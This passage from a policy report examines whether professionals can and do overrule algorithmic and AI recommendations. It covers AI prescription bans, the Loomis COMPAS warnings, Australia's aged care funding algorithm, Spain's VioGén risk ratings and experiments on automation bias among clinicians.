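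Local authorities have since repeated the prescription ban. Beijing proposed one in August 2023 (Liang, *Beijing to ban AI-generated online medical prescriptions*, 2023). Hunan province followed in February 2025, while health care providers were rushing to adopt generative AI (Radio Free Asia, *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions*, 2025). The repetition may simply be how national rules reach the provinces, but it may also mean that officials doubted whether clinics were obeying the national ban.

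A ban on generated prescriptions is easier to enforce than a rule that doctors must think for themselves. An inspector can look for software that fills in the drug and the dose, but cannot easily tell whether a doctor who typed them had copied an AI tool's suggestion from another window.

China's national *Management Standard for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis Technology* (2017) also required physicians to have more than five years of clinical experience in the relevant specialty and to complete training at a designated centre before using diagnostic AI. This experience and training make a reviewer more likely to recognise a wrong diagnosis, which a "for reference only" label alone cannot do.

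Japan's health ministry made the physician's role explicit in a 2018 notice. The ministry's summary, *On the Relationship Between Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act and Programs That Support Diagnosis and Treatment Using AI*, describes AI as only a support tool that presents information and makes parts of the physician's work more efficient. The physician diagnoses and treats the patient, and is responsible for the final decision. The ministry was applying an existing rule, since Article 17 allows only physicians to practise medicine.

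The ministry expects this arrangement to last "at least for the time being", whereas China's Supreme People's Court ruled out AI judges however advanced the technology becomes. Neither position covers how a doctor or judge should examine a recommendation. The Japan Radiological Society addresses part of this in its *Management Guidelines for the Clinical Use of AI-Based Diagnostic Imaging Support Software* (2025), the second edition of guidelines first published in 2021. The guidelines treat compliance with device law as only a starting point and also cover user education and quality control, including changes in performance after a developer retrains the software.

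### The warnings ordered in State v. Loomis

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on written warnings when it allowed judges to see risk scores. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the assessment when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula the tool's maker kept secret.

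The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report that includes the scores must warn the judge that:

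- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores
- the scores rely on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin
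- its developer designed it for decisions by the corrections department after sentencing, not for sentencing itself

The warnings are unusually specific, and the court wanted officials to update them as evidence changed. They give a judge good reason to be sceptical, but they do not help her work out whether a particular defendant's score is wrong. According to the first warning, she cannot examine the formula, whereas under the FDA's fourth criterion the developer should give a doctor enough information to review the recommendation. A 2017 comment in the Harvard Law Review also criticised the warnings for giving judges no sense of how strong the criticisms of the tool were.

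The duty to cite independent factors is more useful because it puts part of the judge's reasoning on the record. It still cannot show what the judge would have decided without the score. In Loomis's case, the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may have been right, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and nobody could rerun the hearing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

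### Can a disclaimer change a product's status?

Under EU law, a disclaimer does not exempt software from the medical device rules if the manufacturer otherwise presents it for a medical purpose. The Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose based on the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation together. If a company advertised an app that "spots sepsis early" but wrote "not for diagnosis" at the bottom of the screen, a regulator deciding what the app was for would count the advertisement against the company.

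A "for information only" disclaimer is especially weak in the EU because Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation covers software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions. Such software is at least a class IIa device, which requires an independent assessment before sale. It can be in class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. If the software uses AI, the required assessment also makes it high-risk under the AI Act's rules for regulated products.

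In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency likewise does not accept a general statement that a product is not a medical device if its labelling or advertising makes or implies medical claims. A manufacturer can still narrow what a product is for, but must do so consistently. A searchable library of treatment guidelines may fall outside the device rules because it does not analyse anyone's records. If the company adds a feature that reads a patient's blood results and picks a treatment, the old disclaimer no longer describes the product.

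The EU and the US can classify the same software differently, even when both disregard a "for reference only" label. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses for a medical purpose. The FDA lists warnings about drug interactions and allergies among the functions that can fall outside the definition of a device. That exemption depends partly on whether the doctor can review the basis for the warning, and the EU has no equivalent. A hospital should therefore not assume that a tool is low-risk because another country leaves it unregulated.

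### The case for the label and the case against it

A clear label can stop people from treating the tool as the decision-maker. A doctor in Japan cannot tell a patient that the computer decided to send him home, because the ministry has made her responsible. The label can also support a junior nurse who disagrees with a score. If her manager asks why she called a doctor to a "low-risk" patient, she can point to the hospital's rule that the score does not replace her judgement.

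Labels are easy to add, and a specific one can change what a careful user does. A nurse can check whether "Not validated in patients under 16" applies to her patient, but "for reference only" is just a general caution. The Loomis warnings are closer to the specific kind, although judges could not act on all of them.

The strongest objection is that the label may not describe what staff actually do. If they follow nearly every recommendation because they have no time to do otherwise, the tool effectively makes the decisions, and the label hides this from patients and inspectors. It can also leave a nurse responsible for a decision she had little chance to change. A later section covers legal liability in such cases.

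A good tool and a good doctor should usually agree, so high agreement does not prove that the label is false. Its truth depends on whether the doctor would have noticed and acted if the tool had been wrong. An organisation should keep the label for its benefits, but should not present it as evidence that anyone is exercising independent judgement.

### Testing for reference-only use

An organisation should not describe its use of AI recommendations as reference-only unless the people who receive them have other evidence, have time to weigh it, and face no greater burden for disagreeing than for agreeing.

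The evidence has to come from outside the tool. A nurse with a NEWS2 score can look at the patient, touch his skin and ask him what is wrong. A doctor who sees only the same six readings on a screen can check the addition but has little basis for disagreeing with the result. A written explanation from the tool does not solve this, since it may repeat the same mistake. The doctor needs access to the patient, the original records or a colleague who has seen him.

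An organisation should measure how much time reviewers have for each case on a normal busy day. Suppose an assessor has six working hours to review 60 proposed changes to people's home care, which leaves six minutes for each, including opening the file. If reading the care notes takes ten minutes and ringing the family takes another ten, she can properly review at most 18 cases. The organisation would have to cut her caseload or send her only the most dangerous recommendations.

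Disagreeing with a recommendation brings paperwork, delay and worry about what colleagues will think. If the assessor can accept a recommendation with one click but needs 15 minutes to fill in a form rejecting it, she is under pressure to accept. A manager who questions her about every rejection, but never about an acceptance, adds to that pressure. The organisation could ask for a short reason in both cases, or have her record her own view before she sees the recommendation. Managers should also examine some of her acceptances. The next section covers Australia's aged care tool and VioGén, a Spanish police system, whose output professionals could not or did not overrule.

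Hospitals sometimes have good reason to make a tool's recommendation harder to override in one direction. Staff can override a low NEWS2 score to give a patient more care, but a hospital may want a senior doctor to approve less care than a high score calls for. This can protect patients when a nurse is tired or overconfident. However, the high score is then no longer just a reference for the nurse, because she needs approval to give less care. The hospital should make this a written rule and ensure that she can reach the senior doctor quickly.

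When a tool fails the test, the organisation can give reviewers more evidence, time or freedom to disagree. If none of these is possible, as with an alarm that staff must act on within seconds, the organisation should treat the tool's output as the decision. Before anyone depends on the tool, the organisation then needs to test it to that standard and decide what staff will do when it fails.

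## What happens when professionals cannot or do not overrule the tool?

Australian aged care assessors cannot change the level of home care funding that an algorithm assigns to an older person, even when they believe it is too low. Spanish police officers can raise the risk rating that the VioGén tool gives a woman who has reported her partner for violence, but they seldom do. In both countries, the tool's result usually stands even though a professional has spoken to the person at risk.

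### From interview to funding level in Australia

Australia's Support at Home programme subsidises help with tasks such as showering, dressing and cleaning so that older people can stay in their homes. An assessor, typically a nurse or allied health professional, interviews the applicant at home or by phone and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire on physical, cognitive and social needs. The assessor can add any of 11 clinically validated tests.

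One algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level, and a second sets the person's priority in the queue. An official called an assessment delegate issues the formal decision. The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. An error of one level can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year in care.

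The funding algorithm works in three layers, according to internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026). The first covers what the person can do for herself, the second how well her present arrangements meet her needs, and the third "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than those of similar people. The legal rules spell out the first two layers but not the equations for the third. The department insists that the algorithm follows fixed rules and so is not artificial intelligence, but the assessor has to accept the result either way.

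Some results look plainly wrong to the people who did the interviews. HelloCare's *Algorithms overriding clinicians* (2025) describes a woman with vascular dementia and other illnesses who needed care around the clock. The tool classed her as having no impairment. This is a trade publication's account of one case, and it leaves unclear whether the fault was in the algorithm or in the answers entered.

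### How assessors lost the power to override

In May 2025, the department's guide allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's result, and the software had an override button. A new assessment manual had reversed this guidance by 1 November, when the new Aged Care Act took effect and the algorithm began to set funding. HelloCare reports that assessment organisations learned of the change only days earlier.

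Assessors still have the button, but may now use it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. They may not use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing made no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, although it told assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

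The department gave a legal reason. Under the new Act, a delegate must classify people by the criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and the department reads rule 81-10 as leaving no room for a different level. Senator Paul Scarr, who sits on the committee that examined those rules, objected in a speech that rule 81-10 does not mention overriding (Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*). The rules contain no explicit ban on overrides, but Scarr and the department can both be right, because a rule that fixes the criteria for each level can still rule out discretion.

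The evidence behind the algorithm did not settle whether it could work without a human decision-maker. In 2023 the department ran a three-month trial of the questionnaire, which produced 22,002 assessments. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data, and the consultants gave their opinion mainly on a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. They were not asked to assess whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human. They also said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before it directly affected funding.

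In October 2025, staff prepared answers to likely questions, including how anyone would know the result was right without clinical judgement. Their draft answer relied on those 22,000 assessments and on future monitoring. An assessor could not use either to check whether the level on her screen was right for the woman she had just interviewed.

### What the review requests show

An older person who disagrees with her classification can ask the department in writing to reconsider it within 28 days. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of the 989 by early June 2026.

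| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Department affirmed the decision | 92 |
| Department varied it or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 |

Of the 224 decisions that the department either affirmed or changed, it changed 59%. People with the strongest grievances are the most likely to apply and persist, so this percentage is not the tool's error rate. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If that pace continued, fewer than 1 in 100 people asked for a review.

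Other applicants may also have received the wrong level. Applicants often do not know how the algorithm reached its result, and a woman with dementia may not realise that her level is too low. Senator Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens told the Senate about an older couple who were too frightened of the algorithm to apply for an assessment, so they would not appear in any count. The providers' association Ageing Australia says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These examples are enough to justify an investigation, but they do not show how many people are affected.

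A review after the decision also does little for someone who is getting worse quickly. Allman-Payne said the process takes at least 90 days. This problem became clear early for people with motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses the body. On 3 June 2026, the government created a priority assessment pathway for them, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases.

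A pathway for one diagnosis leaves out people with other fast-moving illnesses and does not change the algorithm. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) had already argued in April that an inquiry into complaints alone could miss the central problem. An assessor able to override the algorithm could have raised the priority of the first patient she met with a fast-moving illness, without waiting for a minister to notice the pattern.

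### The government's case for consistency

The government's main argument is that assessors' discretion was unfair. Senator Nita Green made this argument in the debate of 2 July 2026, recorded in OpenAustralia's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026). She said that in 2024–25 about 20 to 25% of home care packages nationally were at level 4, the highest level of the old programme, but in some jurisdictions up to 60% were. People with similar needs received different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Generous decisions in one place also made people elsewhere wait longer.

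Consistency is a serious argument against letting assessors overrule the tool, because the budget is limited. If one assessor gives every frail client the top level of support, a stricter assessor's clients wait longer and get less. An algorithm gives two people with identical answers the same result, and if assessors cannot overrule it, a persuasive family cannot talk them into changing it.

Green's figures do not prove her explanation. Allman-Payne replied that one area may have had more people with complex needs. To tell which explanation is right, the department would have to compare people with similar needs in different places, and Allman-Payne said it had given the committee no such evidence. Even if assessors were inconsistent, an algorithm could be consistent and still underrate everyone with a particular illness.

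Green also pointed to A$4 billion of unspent money in people's care accounts when the new Act began. Some people may have received more than they needed, while others may have been unable to find a care worker. When an opponent raised a separate underspend of A$1.4 billion, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

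Rae said that restoring the override would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and add about five months to waiting times. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) calls both claims unsubstantiated. The cost estimate is also hard to interpret because Rae did not say what period it covers. If moving up one level costs A$20,000 a year, the largest gap between levels, A$6 billion would pay for 300,000 people to move up one level for a year, or 75,000 people for four years.

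The government's estimate may be too high. If assessors would raise that many people, they disagree with the algorithm very often, and we cannot tell from the estimate whether the assessors would be far too generous or the algorithm is far too strict. Allman-Payne took the estimate as confirmation that the tool exists to save money.

### Three proposals for restoring human judgement

The Senate passed the override bill on 2 July 2026, with only Labor, the governing party, voting against it. The bill would let assessors override the algorithm when, in their professional judgement, its result was wrong. It would also give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 the right to a new assessment. The bill also needed to pass the House of Representatives, and it had not become law by late October.

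On the day of the vote, Rae promised a narrower route of his own. A delegate who thinks the tool has not captured a person's complex circumstances will be able to refer the case to the System Governor, the head of the health department, who can then change the result. Rae expected this to help only a "small number of people". Delegates could already send an assessment back if they found errors in it, but that does not help when the answers are right and the result is still unsafe.

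The Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026) reports that on 18 August, the day after a television investigation by *Four Corners*, the Senate backed a motion demanding that the government abolish the tool. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October.

On 26 October the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report finding that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision in defined circumstances.

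| Proposal | Who could change the result | When | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | The assessor | Whenever her professional judgement says the result is wrong | Through the Senate, not yet law |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | The assessment delegate | When the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | The department "noted" it |
| Government's escalation route | The head of the health department, on referral | In exceptional circumstances | Expected to begin in January 2027 |

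The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, doubted that the government's route would be enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. His doubt was reasonable, because the person who has met the applicant would have to persuade an official who has not, and a single office could correct only as many cases as it could decide. A later section covers how to design such a route.

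Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson as writing that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...". He also found that the department's 2023 trials and consultations covered earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

His investigation collected complaints, including one from a family whose mother, ill with a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months (Socialmag, *Aide à domicile*). It did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often people received a wrong result. The report is strong evidence that the government built and ran the system badly, but it does not show whether assessors would have set better levels than the algorithm did.

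The Ombudsman also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their work requires, which supports some of the government's caution. Unqualified assessors may override the tool wrongly, so the department would need to fix this before giving every assessor the unrestricted power in the Senate bill. The Ombudsman's version is somewhat safer because it gives the power to delegates and sets a test for using it.

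In November, a Senate committee's interim report also called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. The government has announced an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority, due in the first half of 2027. If the review compares the algorithm's results with careful clinical assessments of the same people, it could provide the evidence that both sides lack.

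### VioGén, where officers may raise the rating

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to coordinate the protection of women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer fills in a form about each case. The version used before 2025 had 35 questions on matters such as weapons, threats, the man's jealousy and the woman's vulnerability. The software weighs the answers and rates the risk that the man will attack her again.

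Until 2025 there were five ratings: unappreciated, low, medium, high and extreme. "Unappreciated" meant the form had detected no specific risk. The rating determines how much protection police provide, from occasional contact at the lowest rating to a permanent guard at the highest. Officers reassess the woman as her case develops, and sooner when the rating is high.

An officer can raise a VioGén rating he thinks is too low, but he cannot lower one he thinks is too high. This restriction protects women from an officer who does not believe them or who wants to reduce his station's workload. The NEWS2 rule similarly allows a nurse's concern to add care whatever the score, but unlike VioGén's rule, it does not forbid a correction in the other direction.

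Officers seldom overrule VioGén's ratings. *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reported that they left about 95% of ratings unchanged. The New York Times gave the same figure in *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024). The article describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who reported her husband to police near Madrid in January 2022 after he beat her. VioGén rated her risk as low, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death.

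The 95% figure does not by itself show careless review, and it includes cases in which an officer thought the rating was too high but could not lower it. Judging the quality of review requires knowing how many of the unchanged ratings were too low and how many of those an attentive officer could have recognised at the time, and an override rate measures neither.

In January 2025 the ministry introduced VioGén 2, which revised the forms and abolished the "unappreciated" rating, so every active case is now rated at least low. Police no longer tell a woman at the bottom of the scale that they see no risk to her, and she qualifies for at least the protection that goes with a low rating. The change does not make officers more likely to correct a "low" that should be "high". Both accounts of the 95% figure predate VioGén 2, so they cannot show whether officers now raise ratings more often.

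### What a death after a low rating can prove

The New York Times found that courts had reviewed 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and that the tool had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. A low rating therefore does not guarantee safety. However, the figures do not show that officers would have saved many of these women if they had trusted their own judgement.

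Part of the reason is that most women in such a system have low ratings. In an invented example, police assess 100,000 women and rate 85,000 of them low and 15,000 higher. Partners later kill 55 of the women rated low and 45 of those rated higher. The risk is about 0.6 per 1,000 in the lower group and 3 per 1,000 in the higher one, so the tool has separated the groups quite well, but more than half of the women who died had low ratings.

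To save the 55, officers would have had to pick them out from 85,000 women with low ratings, about 1 in 1,500. Raising one low rating in 20 at random would have added 4,250 women to the higher group, including about three of the 55. Good officers would do better than chance, because they might notice that a woman is too frightened to answer or that her husband has followed her to the station. The deaths alone do not show how much better they would do.

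Hindsight also makes the signs seem clearer than they were. After a killing, a threat in the victim's file looks like a clear warning, but the files of many women who survive contain similar threats. The officer in a fatal case accepted the tool's rating, but no record shows what he would have chosen without it, and he may have judged the risk to be low himself.

Some women with high ratings probably survived because police guarded them, so the number of deaths in that group understates how dangerous their partners were. This makes a tool look less accurate when police use its ratings to protect women effectively.

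In a fairer test, officers would record their own rating before seeing VioGén's, and researchers would then compare both ratings with what happened to women who received similar protection. The Rome triage study came closer to this by comparing nurses' categories with NEWS2 scores for the same patients. Both methods missed some of the sickest of them.

None of this excuses careless review. If an officer ignored an explicit death threat because the tool rated the risk "low", he failed to do his job, regardless of what the average officer would have done. Investigators can establish that from the file and from what he knew, but a low rating followed by a death is not enough to prove it.

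### An absent power and an unused one

When professionals have no power to override the tool, the conflict is visible. Assessors complain to journalists, families request reviews, and Parliament can debate the written rule and change it to restore the power. Disagreement leaves no such record when professionals can override the tool but don't. If a Spanish officer doubts a rating but leaves it unchanged, the file looks exactly like that of an officer who agreed.

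Professionals who cannot override the tool may also look for a way around the rule. Australian assessors still control the answers that go into the tool. An assessor who believes a man needs level 5 could describe him as less mobile than he is, to make that result more likely. There is no evidence of how often this happens. The false description would help the man, but it would also corrupt the data that the department says it will use to refine the algorithm, and it would reward assessors who know how the scoring works.

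An organisation can study disagreement even where it does not allow overrides. Australia's department could ask assessors to record the level they would have chosen, without that choice affecting the result. After a few months it would know how often assessors disagree with the algorithm, in which direction and about whom. Clinicians could then examine a sample of the disputed cases to test both the government's fear that assessors are too generous and the critics' claim that the algorithm underrates people. Spain could learn something similar from officers' own ratings, including cases where they would have set a lower level.

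Restoring Australian assessors' power to overrule the tool would not guarantee that they used it. If assessors have no time to defend a different level and expect trouble for choosing one, the override rate could be close to Spain's 5%, and the tool would still set most people's funding. Ministers could then cite the low rate as proof that the algorithm had been right.

### Workload, blame and one-sided reasons

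Long queues and staff shortages make it harder for professionals to disagree with the tool. In Australia, about 113,150 people were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days (Australian National Audit Office, *Aged care single assessment system*). An assessor who spends an extra hour arguing for one client makes the next client wait longer. In Spain, an officer who raises a rating commits colleagues to more calls and patrols, and he may see little point in raising it if his station has no one to send.

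Fear of blame can push a professional to overrule a tool or to accept its result. An assessor who grants more than the algorithm advised may have to justify the cost, while one who accepts its result can say that she followed the rules. A Spanish officer has mixed incentives. He can only raise a woman's risk rating, and doing so should protect him from blame if her partner attacks. But a low rating also gives him an explanation if he does nothing. Officers accept the tool's rating 95% of the time, which suggests that many feel protected by it or simply agree with it.

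Accepting the tool's result did not protect Australian assessors from blame. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department held assessors responsible when the tool produced an inappropriate result. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, said the department had "missed the point". An assessor who sees that the level is wrong cannot change it, although the department is partly right, since a wrong answer in the questionnaire leads to a wrong level. A later section covers legal responsibility.

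The Australian software asks assessors for a reason when they override its result, but the department's papers mention no such request when assessors accept it. The department also planned to monitor overrides from the first day. If an organisation's assessors overrode results outside the guidance, officials would raise it as part of managing the organisation's contract, though they promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. These organisations hold five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total, so their managers will want few overrides, even where the guidance still permits them.

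When professionals give written reasons for overriding the tool, colleagues can check their decisions, and a pattern across many overrides may reveal a fault in the tool. The problem is that they don't have to give reasons for accepting its recommendation. The Senate bill would partly change this by requiring every decision notice to explain how the assessor used the algorithm and how their own judgement affected the outcome, even when they agreed with the algorithm.

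Experiments can separate these pressures from automation bias, and the next section covers them.

### Laws that protect an override

A law can give professionals the power to override a tool without protecting them from punishment for using it. Under the Australian bill, neither the tool nor any other requirement in the rules could limit an assessor's discretion. Because this provision would be in an Act, a future government could not remove it by rewriting a manual or a regulation. But the senators' descriptions of the bill do not mention protection from an employer, so an assessment organisation could presumably still give fewer shifts to an assessor whose overrides attracted the department's attention.

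California's SB 1120 also gives professionals the power to overrule the tool, since only a licensed professional may deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes a little closer to protecting them because it requires organisations to give overseers authority and support. Regulators enforce this duty against the organisation, but it does not clearly give a nurse a claim of her own if her manager disciplines her for rejecting a recommendation.

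In the United States, Senator Edward Markey has proposed a Right to Override Act that would let clinicians override the output of AI systems based on their professional judgement and forbid employers to retaliate against them for it. The ban on retaliation matters most for junior staff, who often see the patient first and have the most to lose from a dispute with a manager.

Even with protection from retaliation, a doctor who overrides a correct warning and injures a patient should have to answer for it, as she would for any other clinical decision. The law can let a hospital examine whether her decision was sound but forbid it to punish her merely for disagreeing with the tool. In practice, legitimate review may be hard to tell apart from retaliation, particularly if the hospital reviews only overrides. A clinician could prove unfair treatment much more easily if her employer also had to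 keep records of how it reviews colleagues who accept the tool's advice.

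## Do reviewers catch the tool's mistakes?

In experiments, reviewers miss many of a tool's mistakes, even when they have evidence against the recommendation and are free to reject it. Some groups do much better than others, perhaps because they differ in what other information they can see and whether they learned the job without the tool. To measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, researchers need cases in which they know the tool is wrong, so most use past cases with known outcomes or plant errors in the tool's advice.

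### Nurses given misleading predictions

*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes how engineers at the university tested 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed 10 patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. They always had the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. For some patients, they also saw an AI-predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care. For others, they saw AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

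The researchers then compared how well people distinguished emergency patients from others with and without the tool. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67% better with the tool when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

Here, a fall of more than 100% means that people worried more about the stable patients than about the emergency patients. Suppose a nurse working alone rates her concern at 8 for an emergency patient and 4 for a stable one. If that four-point gap shrinks by 100%, she rates them the same, and if it shrinks by 120%, she is slightly more worried about the stable patient.

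Without the algorithm, nurses easily handled some of the cases it got wrong, but they lost that ability when they saw its misleading prediction. The notes did not restore it, even when the highlighted data failed to support the prediction. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the notes had. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers do not think participants were lazy or chose to leave the decision to the AI.

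These results may overstate the danger on a real ward. Nearly all the participants were students, and they worked from a screen, so they could not see whether a patient was grey and sweating. The largest drops also came from the most misleading predictions, and the experiment does not show how often a hospital's tool would make one. But ward nurses have less time, and a brief from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, says automation bias is more likely under time pressure or a high workload. The FDA's case for regulating urgent tools rests partly on the same point.

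### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

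Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The second group also ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

Those averages include the three cases in which both groups got the same kind of advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the three cases with errors was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

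The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also had no untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because the tool was wrong half the time and attentive doctors had many chances to become suspicious. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a similar trial with ChatGPT-5.1, found that warning cues raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points. The next section covers such remedies.

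In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested categories that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions made even very experienced readers less accurate, though they affected inexperienced readers more. According to the research summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues later found that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

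In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded what each doctor decided about a case before seeing the tool's answer, which neither the Ohio State study nor the Pakistani trial did. They gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 written questions each. Each doctor first answered a question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI tool that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctor judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

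With CORA, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, so CORA clearly helped them overall. It was less clear whether they could spot its mistakes. In the 48 decisions where the doctors started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 31 times (65%).

Doctors who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

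This is a problem for any rule that relies on professionals checking the basis for a recommendation, as the FDA's fourth criterion does. These doctors checked the sources, and were most likely to be misled when the sources looked convincing. The numbers are small, and the citations may not be the only cause, because the wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have been more plausible. Still, a hospital should not assume that adding references to a tool's output will help doctors reject its mistakes.

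### What a catch rate is worth

Reviewers who catch many of a tool's errors may still not reduce the total, because they also reject some correct recommendations. Suppose a tool errs in 50 of 1,000 cases and reviewers wrongly override 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, adding 19 errors. The table shows what happens if they catch 40% or 80% of the tool's mistakes.

| | No review | Reviewers catch 40% | Reviewers catch 80% |
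|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors that remain | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Errors that reviewers add | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 50 | 49 | 29 |

If a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers wrongly override 19 correct ones, the reviewers have to catch more than 38% of the tool's errors to reduce the total. At a 40% catch rate, they correct 20 errors and add 19, for a net reduction of one.

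Reviewers have a harder time reducing total errors when the tool is more accurate. If it errs in only 10 of 1,000 cases, the same reviewers would wrongly override about 20 of its 990 correct outputs. Even if they caught all 10 mistakes, there would be about 20 errors instead of 10. Reviewers of a very accurate tool therefore reduce total errors only if they rarely override it when it is right.

The dermatology study's published counts allow the same calculation with real doctors. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors' final answer was right in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34%. In the other 644 decisions CORA was right, but the doctors' final answer was wrong in 67, about 10%.

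| Who decides | Wrong answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 215 |
| Doctors who have seen CORA's answer | 128 |
| CORA alone | 92 |

On these questions, patients would have done best if everyone had accepted CORA's answer. That does not mean a clinic should do so, because the questions came from existing test collections, which CORA's underlying model may have seen in training, and there was no patient to examine or ask about symptoms. The result does show that doctors can benefit from a tool and still make its output worse when they review it.

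A small overall harm rate can hide how reviewers respond when a tool is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. In 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%), pathologists adopted a wrong AI prediction in a way that met the study's strict definition of harm. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so this happened in 10% of the cases where it could have. That is still a good result, and the trial found more gains in accuracy than losses.

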